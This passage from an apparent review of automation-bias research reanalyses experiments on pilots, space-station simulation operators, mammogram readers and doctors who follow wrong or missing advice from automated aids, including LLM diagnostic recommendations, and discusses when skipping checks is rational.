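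For half of the crews in each group, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every directive. This prompt had no significant effect. It did not indicate which directives were wrong, since it appeared with the correct ones too. People can easily stop noticing a prompt that appears every time.

The benefit of learning about the errors is less certain than Skitka's report suggests. She compares the three groups using an *F* ratio, which grows as the groups differ more than chance would predict. She reports a value of 12.80, which would practically rule out chance. But with 32 crews in each group, the averages and standard deviations in the table give an *F* of only about 3.8. Differences that large would occur about 3% of the time if training had no effect. The numerator of the ratio is about 12.6, so she may have printed that instead of the ratio.

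It is also unclear which part of the training worked. The third group received both the order to verify and the explanation of the errors, so the explanation alone can account for no more than the difference between the second and third groups. Skitka reports that this difference was also significant, but her figures don't support that. A gap of 0.72 errors between groups of this size and variability would occur by chance about one time in seven.

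Students ordered to verify followed an average of 0.53 fewer wrong directives than those with ordinary training, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. We therefore can't conclude that the order had no effect. The order and the explanation may each have helped a little.

It makes sense that this training would affect commission errors more than omission errors. A student who has resolved to check every directive is reminded to do so whenever one appears. To catch an unannounced event, the student has to keep scanning the gauges throughout the flight without a reminder, while also steering, and understanding the danger of omission errors does not free any attention for that.

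The experimenters tested the students straight after the training, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts. The students had just heard that people tend to follow wrong directives, and could guess that they were about to see some. Someone who hears the same explanation once a year and then sees thousands of correct recommendations may behave differently.

The professional pilots in the 2001 study showed no effect of training. Pilots already learn to cross-check instruments, so they may have gained little from being told why. If all 48 flew in pairs, there were also only 24 crews to divide among the training conditions, so a benefit as modest as the students' would have been hard to detect.

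Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The student experiment is compatible with the literal claim, because even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong directives. The evidence does not show that training is useless, though readers will probably take the review to mean that. The experiment suggests that explaining the errors to people reduces one kind of error, but a small pilot study failed to show the same benefit. Neither study tested long or repeated training, or training in which people experience the automation's failures for themselves.

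A more recent experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI-based system supports giving people information about errors. Participants who learned about errors the system could make verified its output more than those who received only general information. Participants who instead learned that they were responsible for the decision did not verify more than the general-information group. Those who verified more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. Telling people that they are responsible is a weaker measure than making them expect to justify what they did, which may explain why the responsibility result seems to contradict the student accountability experiment.

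*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of AI systems. Skitka's results suggest that these standards should cover the mistakes people make when using a system as well as the system's own. Her student participants with ordinary training had heard only about the aid's mistakes, and they followed 64% of its wrong directives.

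## Measuring how much people check: the space-station experiments

Skitka had to infer from written scenarios that her students followed wrong directives because they had not looked at the gauges. At the Berlin Institute of Technology, Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues used a simulation that recorded every reading people looked at, so the researchers could see what someone had checked before following bad advice. The record also let them answer an older objection to the idea of complacency, that a person who rarely checks a reliable machine may be acting sensibly.

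### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency without a normative model of how often the person should have looked. Someone with several displays to watch can't look at all of them at once, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible. Moray and Inagaki called monitoring at about the right rate "eutactic". Moray pointed out in 2003 that people can also be too sceptical and check too much.

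They also thought the label was unfair. Aerossurance quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

Their argument extends the simple rule for when checking pays. That rule assumed that a check always finds the error, which real checks often don't. Write *d* for the chance that a check finds an error that is there, and as before *p* for the chance that the output is wrong, *L* for the loss if the error gets through and *c* for the cost of the check. Checking then pays on average when

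*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an engineer receives calculations from a program, checking each one takes an hour and catches 60% of errors, and each uncaught error causes 40 hours of rework. If 5% of the calculations are wrong, a check saves an average of 1.2 hours of rework, which is more than the hour it takes. If 2% are wrong, it saves only about half an hour. Over 100 calculations at the 2% rate, an engineer who checks everything spends 100 hours checking and loses about 32 more to missed errors, for a total of about 132 hours, while one who checks nothing loses 80. Not checking is therefore the better choice at that rate, even though the engineer will look careless whenever an error comes to light.

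Researchers have not always heeded the objection. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which develops a questionnaire on the subject, defines complacency in the usual way, as monitoring that is suboptimal or below a normative rate. It then notes that researchers have often measured complacency as a failure to detect an error or a slow response to one. Both measure the result of monitoring, so Moray and Inagaki's careful but unlucky monitor would also be counted as complacent.

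The 1993 gauge experiment had no normative model of checking, but its design allows a rough one. The more reliable automation left two malfunctions for the person to catch every ten minutes, and each lasted ten seconds, so a glance at a random moment had about a one in 30 chance of finding one. The less reliable automation left seven, which raised the chance to about one in nine. Glancing was therefore worthwhile if catching a malfunction was worth the effort of more than 30 glances with the more reliable automation, or more than nine with the less reliable. Glances at least ten seconds apart never catch the same malfunction twice, so each is as useful as the last. This means that if regular glancing is worthwhile at all, the best rate is one glance every ten seconds. Someone who values a catch at more than 30 glances should glance at that rate with either kind of automation.

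*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reaches a similar conclusion using a formal model of a flight simulation, which assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for how they monitored, but became more efficient over time. The paper describes this improvement as inconsistent with complacency. It is evidence against the idea that repeated successes lead people to look less and less, but it doesn't rule out complacency, because people can improve and still look too little.

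### A simulation that records every check

AutoCAMS, the Berlin group's simulation described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), represents the life-support system of a remote space capsule. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. Now and then one of nine faults occurs, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, and a warning light comes on. The operator has to identify the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the repair was wrong, the light stays red and the operator has to try again.

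Operators also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so they are busy, like the participants in the gauge experiment.

A decision aid displayed a diagnosis along with the alarm. To verify it, the operator could click to reveal tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings an operator would need to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and others required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two changes to the system's settings, because two faults looked alike until the operator made those changes. The program recorded what share of these steps each operator completed between the alarm and the repair order.

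This measure avoids the circularity Dekker criticized, because the researchers set the standard before any error occurred and could apply it even when the aid was right. Someone who skips half the readings has checked incompletely, whether or not anything goes wrong. But the log can't show what the person took in, because a click proves only that a reading was on the screen.

### Practising with failures

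Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this method in 2008 with 24 people. During training, some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that it could be wrong. Both groups left some of the necessary readings unopened, but those who had seen the aid fail left fewer. Letting people see errors goes further than Skitka's training, which only told students about them.

When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it. That is too few to show whether the training prevented errors as well as increasing checking. If the two groups were equal in size, a split as uneven as four errors to one would still arise by chance about a third of the time.

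A companion study from the same year, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested a different kind of failure. Some of its 24 participants experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms monitored the system more closely for unannounced faults and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly or make fewer commission errors. Eighteen of the 24 participants followed the first wrong diagnosis.

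People who had experienced a failure seem to have learned that this aid sometimes stays silent, and to have guarded against that. If the failure had simply made them trust the aid less, they should have become warier of everything it did. With only 24 people in the study, a modest effect on the diagnoses could have gone undetected, but 18 errors were enough for a large effect to show. Trainers who use this method therefore probably need to include each kind of failure that matters.

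### Opening every reading and still missing the error

In 2012 Manzey and colleagues reported an experiment with 56 engineering students, who spent about nine hours on it over two days. The students learned to diagnose every fault by hand and passed a test before the experiment began. The researchers then gave three groups of 14 an aid and left a fourth without one. One version of the aid only named the fault, another also listed what to do about it, and the third carried out those actions as soon as the student approved them. The researchers told the students with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

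The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks and then a wrong one. While it was right, students with an aid diagnosed nearly 100% of the faults correctly, compared with 91% for students without one. But 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Unlike Skitka's flight task, this experiment included an unaided group as a comparison for commission errors. Everyone had to name a fault, so the unaided group shows how many people would have gone wrong without the aid. If the aid had made no difference, the unaided group would have made so few of the errors by chance only slightly more than 1% of the time.

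The number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly with how much the aid did. Six followed it when the aid only named the fault, seven when it also listed actions, and five when it carried them out. With 14 students in each group, this is weak evidence against the general pattern Onnasch and her colleagues later found across many experiments. The most automated aid did make students quicker to agree with it. They ordered the correct repair about 21 seconds after the alarm, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two groups, even though all three groups saw the same diagnoses.

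While the aid was working, the students completed an average of 93.5% of the necessary checks, so they were hardly negligent. This figure did not fall significantly over the three blocks, though they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to save effort, since students learned which readings they needed and stopped opening the others.

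Yet 11 of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. The students who caught the error differed from them most clearly in how long they spent on each reading. They slowed down when the readings didn't match the diagnosis, while those who missed the error spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

The most natural interpretation is that these students kept up the routine of checking but no longer compared the readings with the aid's output. They may instead have discounted the readings, noticing the contradiction but dismissing it at once. Manzey and colleagues thought this unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings were unambiguous, but they accepted that the experiment did not settle the matter.

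### Stopping the simulation to ask

The researchers therefore ran another experiment, with 88 engineering students and the most automated version of the aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong. The researchers then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to one another. From the answers and the click log, they could tell whether a student had never opened the evidence, had opened it but couldn't report it, or had understood it and followed the aid anyway.

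They also varied the students' earlier experience with the aid. Half the students got a wrong diagnosis at the start. Within each half, the aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before its final error. All the students expected five blocks of work, so they could not guess when the session would end.

| Experience before the final wrong diagnosis | Followed it after five correct diagnoses | Followed it after 20 correct diagnoses |
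|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 20% followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with fewer than 5% of those who had. This supports a first-failure effect better than the gauge experiments did, and it suggests that one conspicuous failure can be enough to change people's behavior. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in 20, so the size of the benefit from seeing a failure is quite uncertain.

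The early failure also increased checking, from 92.0% of the necessary readings to 97.4%, and that difference lasted through all four blocks. The students' reported trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to roughly its initial level. They were still checking the aid almost completely by then, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the lasting change in checking.

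Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and they did so by three different routes:

- **Not looking.** Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- **Looking but not seeing.** Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower.
- **Discounting.** One reported the contradictory readings correctly and had followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

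By comparison, only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall the readings correctly, so the questions were probably not too hard.

The three students who remembered a normal flow resemble the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that were not there. The log shows that the students had opened the reading, and the Berlin researchers questioned them immediately, which left less time for their memories to change. But a student who had just approved a diagnosis might still have reconstructed the reading from it. Students who notice a contradiction also tend to think about it, which makes it easier to remember. The questionnaire therefore can't fully separate failing to take in the reading from forgetting it within seconds, though in either case the reading did not influence the decision.

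These numbers are very small, and the proportions may well differ elsewhere. Overall error rates certainly vary, since on much the same simulation between about 20% and 75% of people who had never seen a wrong diagnosis followed the first one they were given. The single case of discounting agrees with Skitka's scenario studies, in which people who knew what both sources indicated showed no general preference for the computer.

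The routes also call for different remedies. Showing the readings next to the diagnosis would help someone who never opens them much more than someone who opens them all by habit. The habitual opener might do better to write down each reading before seeing the diagnosis, or to make a diagnosis first and then compare it with the aid's. The Berlin experiments tested neither of these last two methods, but they do show that requiring people to open the evidence is not enough, since 11 of the 18 students who erred in the earlier experiment had opened it.

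### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey combined this work with the older findings in a single model. It begins with a person's tendency to check a particular system too little, which they call complacency potential. This tendency depends on the person's attitudes and personality, and on the system, including how reliable and consistent it is. Whether it affects behaviour depends on circumstances, above all on how much other work competes for attention. When the tendency does affect behaviour, the person gives less attention to the raw information, either by not looking at it or by looking without processing it. This does no harm while the automation is right, but when the automation is wrong, the person may miss a problem or follow a wrong recommendation.

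Two feedback loops change the tendency over time. In the positive loop, a person checks a little less, the automation turns out to be right, and the lack of a penalty encourages them to check even less. Other researchers call this "learned carelessness". In the negative loop, the person experiences a failure, trusts the automation less and checks it more. The positive loop works slowly over many uneventful cases, while a single failure can set off the negative one.

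Manzey and colleagues' experiment with 88 students partly tested these loops, and it supports the negative one much better. One early failure reduced trust, increased checking and was followed by fewer errors. Repeated success did increase trust, as the positive loop predicts, but checking did not decline significantly over four blocks. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses also made no more errors than those who had seen five, and among students with no earlier failure they made fewer. The researchers point out that the positive loop might need months to take effect, and their whole experiment lasted a few hours. The loop is still plausible in working life, but these experiments have not confirmed it.

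Judging by the companion study on missed alarms, people probably keep something like a separate record for each thing the aid does. If missed alarms don't make people check diagnoses, their tendency to check can't simply rise and fall for the aid as a whole.

Discounting also doesn't fit the model well. The model attributes errors to withdrawn attention, but the student who reported every contradictory reading had evidently paid attention. Manzey and colleagues write that the model covers "at least most kinds of automation bias", which seems fair if discounting is rare.

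Parasuraman and Manzey explicitly exclude from their definition of complacency people who lack the competence to verify the automation's output. A novice who accepts an expert system's diagnosis because he could not judge it is not complacent in their sense, since more attention would not help him. In terms of the checking rule, his *d* is close to zero, so checking is never worthwhile, however large the loss. He needs training, or someone else to do the checking. Every student in the Berlin experiments had shown that they could diagnose the faults without the aid, so the results concern people who could check.

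### Did the students have good reason to skip checks?

Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the Berlin method answered Moray and Inagaki's objection. The Berlin researchers had compared people with a normative model and found that they checked less than the model required, so a rational strategy could no longer explain the missing checks.

That claim is too strong. The model includes the readings someone needs to verify a diagnosis completely, but not the time and effort of opening them, whereas Moray and Inagaki asked how much checking is worthwhile. By the standard of complete verification, anyone who ever skips one of those readings will seem to check too little, even if they were right to skip it.

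In the experiment with 56 students, the aid was wrong in one of 19 diagnoses, or about 5% of the time. Suppose that opening the necessary readings took 12 seconds. A wrong repair order wasted the 60 seconds of the repair, and the student then had to find the real fault, so suppose that the student lost two minutes in all. Even if a check always caught the error, it would have saved an average of only about six seconds, half the time it took. A student who wanted to get through the faults quickly would have been right to skip it.

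A wrong repair in a real space capsule could be much worse than losing two minutes. On the same assumptions, a complete check is worthwhile once a wrong repair is as bad as a four-minute delay, and most people would consider losing control of the oxygen supply worse than that. But the emergency was simulated, and the students received €70 for taking part, so how serious they should have considered an error depends on how seriously they were supposed to take the scenario.

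The Berlin researchers told the students to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair, so they can also judge the students by that instruction. A student who skips a check has disobeyed it, whatever the check was worth. This is a good reason to call the student's conduct inadequate, much as the NTSB could hold the officers of the *Royal Majesty* to the practice of taking the ship's position from two sources. But it is not evidence that the student misjudged whether the check was worth making.

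Some of the results look very much like economising on effort. The students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest, where they also had to intervene in the system. Those with the most automated aid were especially likely to skip the interventions. Manzey and colleagues say this resembles complacency, but people who weigh the effort of a check would also check less when checking takes more work.

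An earlier experiment with the same kind of simulation suggests the same. In 2002 Lorenz and colleagues tested an aid that carried out its repair after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it. People with this aid spent more time checking than those with a less automated one. The wait was the same whatever they did, so they gained nothing by approving quickly and lost little by checking. But the groups also worked under different time pressure and improved a good deal with practice, so Manzey and colleagues warn against a firm conclusion.

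Even the extra checking that follows an early failure may be partly rational. A person who doesn't know how often an aid is wrong has to estimate it from experience. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to do this. It adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the record. After 20 correct diagnoses, the estimated chance of an error is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. With an earlier failure as well, it is 2 in 23, or 8.7%, so someone who has seen the aid fail has good reason to check more. But the estimate is about 14% after only five correct diagnoses, so a person following the rule should also check less as the successes accumulate, and the students didn't clearly do that.

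Trainees who see the aid fail one time in five, when the real rate is one in 500, may learn to check far too much. This would be the scepticism that Moray described, the opposite of complacency. The Berlin experiments measured how often people followed wrong diagnoses. A fuller assessment of the training would also count the time they spent confirming correct ones.

Economising explains much less well why some students opened every reading but failed to notice what the readings showed. In the checking rule, they spent most of the effort *c* while *d* fell to almost zero, and nobody carefully weighing effort against benefit would choose that combination. Once a reading is open, comparing it with a diagnosis takes a moment, and skipping the whole check would have saved more effort. This also weakens the objection that the students opened the readings because the instructions asked them to,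 but avoided the harder work of thinking about them. The Berlin experiments are therefore better evidence of a failure of attention in people who opened everything than in people who left some readings closed.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same reduction in attention. If that is right, people's performance might suffer about equally when an aid gives wrong advice and when it gives none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these two failures in a process-control simulation. Participants came to depend on an aid over several trials in which it was always right. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group incorrect advice and the other group no advice. A control group never had an aid.

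Earlier comparisons were weaker because people had more reason to expect one kind of error than the other. Here, the error was the first either group had seen, so both should have been equally surprised.

When the aid was right, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and found the work less demanding. Speed, accuracy and workload all got worse when the aid gave wrong advice or none, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose aid disappeared took longer and became somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to complacency. They attribute the larger effect of wrong advice to automation bias, and conclude that designers should worry more about this bias than about complacency. Earlier research on simple alarms had similarly found that false alarms caused more trouble than missed events.

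The experiment shows that the two failures have different consequences, but not that they have different psychological causes. When an aid that has always offered advice suddenly offers none, people can tell that they have to work out the answer themselves. Wrong advice gives them no such warning, and someone who has stopped examining the evidence can just accept it. The same inattention could therefore do modest harm when advice is missing and serious harm when it is wrong.

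Missing advice is not always so obvious. When the aid stayed silent, Skitka's students could learn of an event only by looking at the gauges, and they missed many of those events. Whether missing advice is the milder failure probably depends on whether people can tell that it is missing.

The companion study on missed alarms is slightly better evidence for a real difference, since training with one kind of failure did not affect how people handled the other. But this result too could reflect what people had learned about the aid rather than two separate weaknesses. A more direct test would expose the same people to both kinds of failure and record which readings they opened each time. A shared lapse of attention would explain both errors if the people who overlook unannounced faults also accept wrong diagnoses without opening the readings. If they are mostly different people, the case for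 treating complacency and automation bias as one phenomenon would be much weaker.

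## Doctors judging cases with computer advice

Students in the Berlin experiments could check a diagnosis against readings that showed whether it was right. A doctor reading an X-ray with a computer's help usually has no such readings, so checking the computer's advice mostly means judging the same X-ray again. The doctor can often work at their own pace, without a second task like steering with a joystick. People in the 1993 gauge experiment caught nearly all failures when they had only one task, so if doctors still err under these conditions, competition between tasks can't be the only cause of automation bias. A doctor's work is also closer than a pilot's to reviewing a program or a research plan.

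### Cancers that the computer failed to mark

In breast screening, specialists called readers examine breast X-rays (mammograms) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software places prompts on areas that may be cancerous. The prompts are meant only to draw attention to these areas, and the reader decides whether they look malignant. R2 ImageChecker, the program used in the main British trial, had marked around 90% of cancers in an earlier evaluation, but it also placed an average of about two prompts per case, so most of its prompts were false.

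In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what mammogram readers do when CAD misses a cancer. They gave 20 readers 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which they chose because CAD had failed on them. The readers recalled so few of the cancer patients for further tests that the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD, to find out whether the cases were hard.

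| What CAD had done | Cancers recalled by readers with CAD | Cancers recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on any mammogram, but the difficulty of the cases doesn't explain the gap between the columns. When those six are excluded, readers with CAD still recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without CAD, although this comparison rests on five cancers.

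The two columns describe different people, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The unaided readers had similar experience and included fewer radiologists, so they weren't obviously better qualified. But they also recalled nine points more of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, even though CAD should have helped the other group with these. The difference was not statistically significant. If it reflects a real difference between the groups, the loss from a missing prompt shrinks from 25 points to 16, and the loss from a misplaced prompt shrinks from 13 points to 4.

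The unaided readers may also have been more willing to recall women in general. They recalled 14% of the healthy women, compared with 10% for the readers with CAD, and a reader who recalls more women will find more cancers even without being better at recognising them. A rough estimate using signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, is that the readers with CAD would have found about 60% of all the cancers instead of 52% if they had recalled 14% of the healthy women. The unaided readers found 68%, so a difference in willingness could explain about half of the gap. However, CAD may itself have made readers less willing to recall women, in which case that half is also an effect of the aid.

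The original British trial avoids the problem, because its 50 readers examined the same 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without. On average, CAD made no significant difference. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the forms on which readers had marked individual features of each image. With CAD, readers marked 4.7 percentage points fewer of the cancerous features that it failed to prompt correctly, but they were 2.0 points more likely to identify correctly prompted features as suspicious. These small gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

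This is better evidence that missing prompts cause missed cancers, and it suggests a much smaller effect than the 25-point gap in the table. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts features and the other counts whole cases, and the 2004 cancers were unusually difficult. Even so, the drop from 46% to 21% isn't a reliable measure of the effect of CAD alone.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, compared readers in the same trial. With CAD, the six readers who were best at telling cancers from healthy cases recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 hardest cancers, while the other 44 recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier ones.

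The loss among the best readers was about 13 decisions out of 89, and the researchers drew the dividing lines after seeing the data. They also chose the best readers by their unaided scores, and people who score exceptionally well once tend to score lower the next time, with or without aid. The 2008 analysis reduced this problem by rating readers on both sessions together. It still found that the most effective 10–20% did worse with CAD on some moderately difficult features that CAD had marked correctly. Skill therefore doesn't seem to protect readers from harm, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

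### Marks where there was no cancer

CAD's false prompts could also cause commission errors by leading readers to see cancer where there is none, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the 2008 analysis, readers rated a harmless area as suspicious 4.9 percentage points more often when they could see a false prompt on it. But all of these images came from women with cancer, so recalling them was right anyway. Readers recalled a woman without identifying her actual cancer 196 times with CAD and 196 times without it.

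In the 2004 study, readers with CAD recalled 8% of the healthy women whose mammograms carried false prompts, while readers without it recalled 13%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but if readers tended to obey the prompts, those with CAD should have recalled more of these women. Readers who see two prompts on an ordinary case probably learn to dismiss most of them. False prompts changed what readers marked on the form, but there is little sign that they caused unnecessary recalls.

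### A missing mark as evidence

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue that "over-reliance" misdescribes some of the errors in which readers missed cancers the computer had not marked, because a missing prompt is evidence that a case is healthy.

The numbers from the British trial support this. In each set of 60 cases, the unmarked ones included six to 11 healthy cases and only one or two cancers. An unmarked case therefore had an 8% to 25% chance of being a cancer, compared with about a third for all cases. All 20 readers who used CAD in the 2004 study had taken part in that trial. In the 2004 set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases (33%) were cancers, and the experimenters did not tell the readers that the aid had become less sensitive. The readers may have made a sensible inference from their experience in the trial,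 which no longer applied.

Alberdi and colleagues describe several ways in which CAD could lead to a missed cancer:

- A reader may stop searching an unmarked image too early.
- A reader may notice an ambiguous sign and decide that it is harmless because CAD has not prompted it. The trial's instructions ruled this out, since readers were supposed to use prompts only as alerts.
- A clinic can follow up only so many women, so a reader whom CAD prompts to recall more of them may start to demand stronger signs before recalling anyone else.
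- Explaining away false prompts may use up time and attention that the reader needs for the rest of the image.

In the last case the reader isn't relying on the computer at all, and might even distrust it. The right remedy therefore depends on which case applies. Requiring readers to record a decision before they see the prompts should help those who cut their search short. It would help readers who have come to demand stronger signs much less, and the extra paperwork would add to the time pressure.

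This extends Moray and Inagaki's objection that a missed signal doesn't prove poor monitoring. But readers may draw a reasonable inference and still give it the wrong weight. The 2004 results allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. With CAD, readers' recall rate was 25 percentage points lower for unmarked cancers and six points lower for healthy women with unmarked mammograms. Suppose that 80 out of 10,000 women have cancer, and that CAD leaves eight of those cancers and 2,000 healthy women's mammograms unmarked. If readers behaved as they did in the study, they would miss two more cancers with CAD than without it, and avoid 120 unnecessary recalls. Many people would reject a trade of one missed cancer for 60 avoided recalls, but others might accept it, and calling the behaviour "over-reliance" assumes that the trade is a bad one.

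Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the measures of trust, reliance and acceptance used in current research on medical AI often fail to capture when a system is useful to clinicians.

### Cancers are much rarer in practice

Half of the cases in the 2004 study were cancers, whereas in screening the share is typically below 1%. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. A woman with the shadow then has a 91% chance of having cancer if half the women tested have it, but only about a 7% chance if eight in 1,000 do. A reader who takes this into account will recall women much more readily in a test than in a clinic.

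In laboratory searches, people generally miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They demand stronger evidence before reporting one and tend to stop searching sooner. Radiologists seem to be affected too. Alberdi and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which the frequency of disease in a set of images influenced radiologists' judgements, and a 2000 study that found only a low correlation between mammogram readers' accuracy in a test and their accuracy in clinical work.

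Readers with and without CAD saw the same cases, so rarity can't explain the difference between them, but it does make the size of that difference a poor guide to screening. On the figures above, a British reader who examines 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 40 cancers, and CAD would leave four of them unmarked. With so few chances to see CAD fail, readers might trust a missing prompt more than those in the study did. Or they might already be so strict that a missing prompt made little further difference.

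### Wrong ratings and wrong diagnoses

CAD prompts only draw attention to an area, whereas newer systems suggest an assessment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on the effect of such suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and gave them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

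| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results are much stronger signs of commission errors than the CAD studies found, and experience reduced the effect without removing it. But the table compares right advice with wrong advice, so part of each drop comes from losing a correct hint, and the harm relative to having no advice is probably smaller. The system's 30% error rate was high enough that an attentive reader could have learned to distrust it, yet most of the less experienced readers erred when it did.

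Language models extend this kind of advice to diagnosis in general. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with errors deliberately added in three of the six cases.

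Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in correct diagnoses was about 29 points on the cases with bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

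The trial gives good evidence that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, even after training. It had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 participants, but the results cover only 44. In a trial this small, the six missing doctors could have changed the results if they differed from the rest.

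Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce automation bias among 72 AI-trained doctors using ChatGPT-5.1. All the doctors received recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

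Like the confidence values in the icing study, the traffic light showed doctors which recommendations to examine. But the researchers had planted the errors, and there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar material may make it too, and the light could then turn green for a wrong diagnosis. Repeating the trial with errors the language model made on its own would show how much of the benefit remains.

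In both language-model trials, half of the recommendations given to the affected doctors were wrong. A doctor who catches one bad recommendation has reason to examine the next more closely, so doctors may be less alert to each error when errors are rarer. Errors planted for a trial may also be more or less convincing than those an aid makes on its own. The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to the harm from an aid that errs once in 100 cases.

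### Does it depend on how hard the advice is to verify?

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from human factors and health care. They found automation bias among people doing only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify. They concluded that the bias is associated with cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands, which can come from doing several tasks at once or from a single difficult check.

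This would explain why people with one task did so well in the gauge experiment, where they could tell at a glance whether the automation had failed. In the checking rule, advice that is hard to verify increases the time and effort a check takes, *c*, and lowers the chance that the check will find an error, *d*. For example, a radiologist who looks at a faint shadow a second time may make the same mistake again.

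The review can't establish this explanation, because the studies differed in much besides the difficulty of checking, and few tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports a more direct test, which varied the complexity of prescribing tasks and whether participants were interrupted. Participants made both omission and commission errors when the computer's alerts were incorrect, but neither complexity nor interruptions affected the bias. That counts against a simple link with cognitive load. But a more complex prescription isn't necessarily much harder to verify if the prescriber can look up the drugs in a reference.

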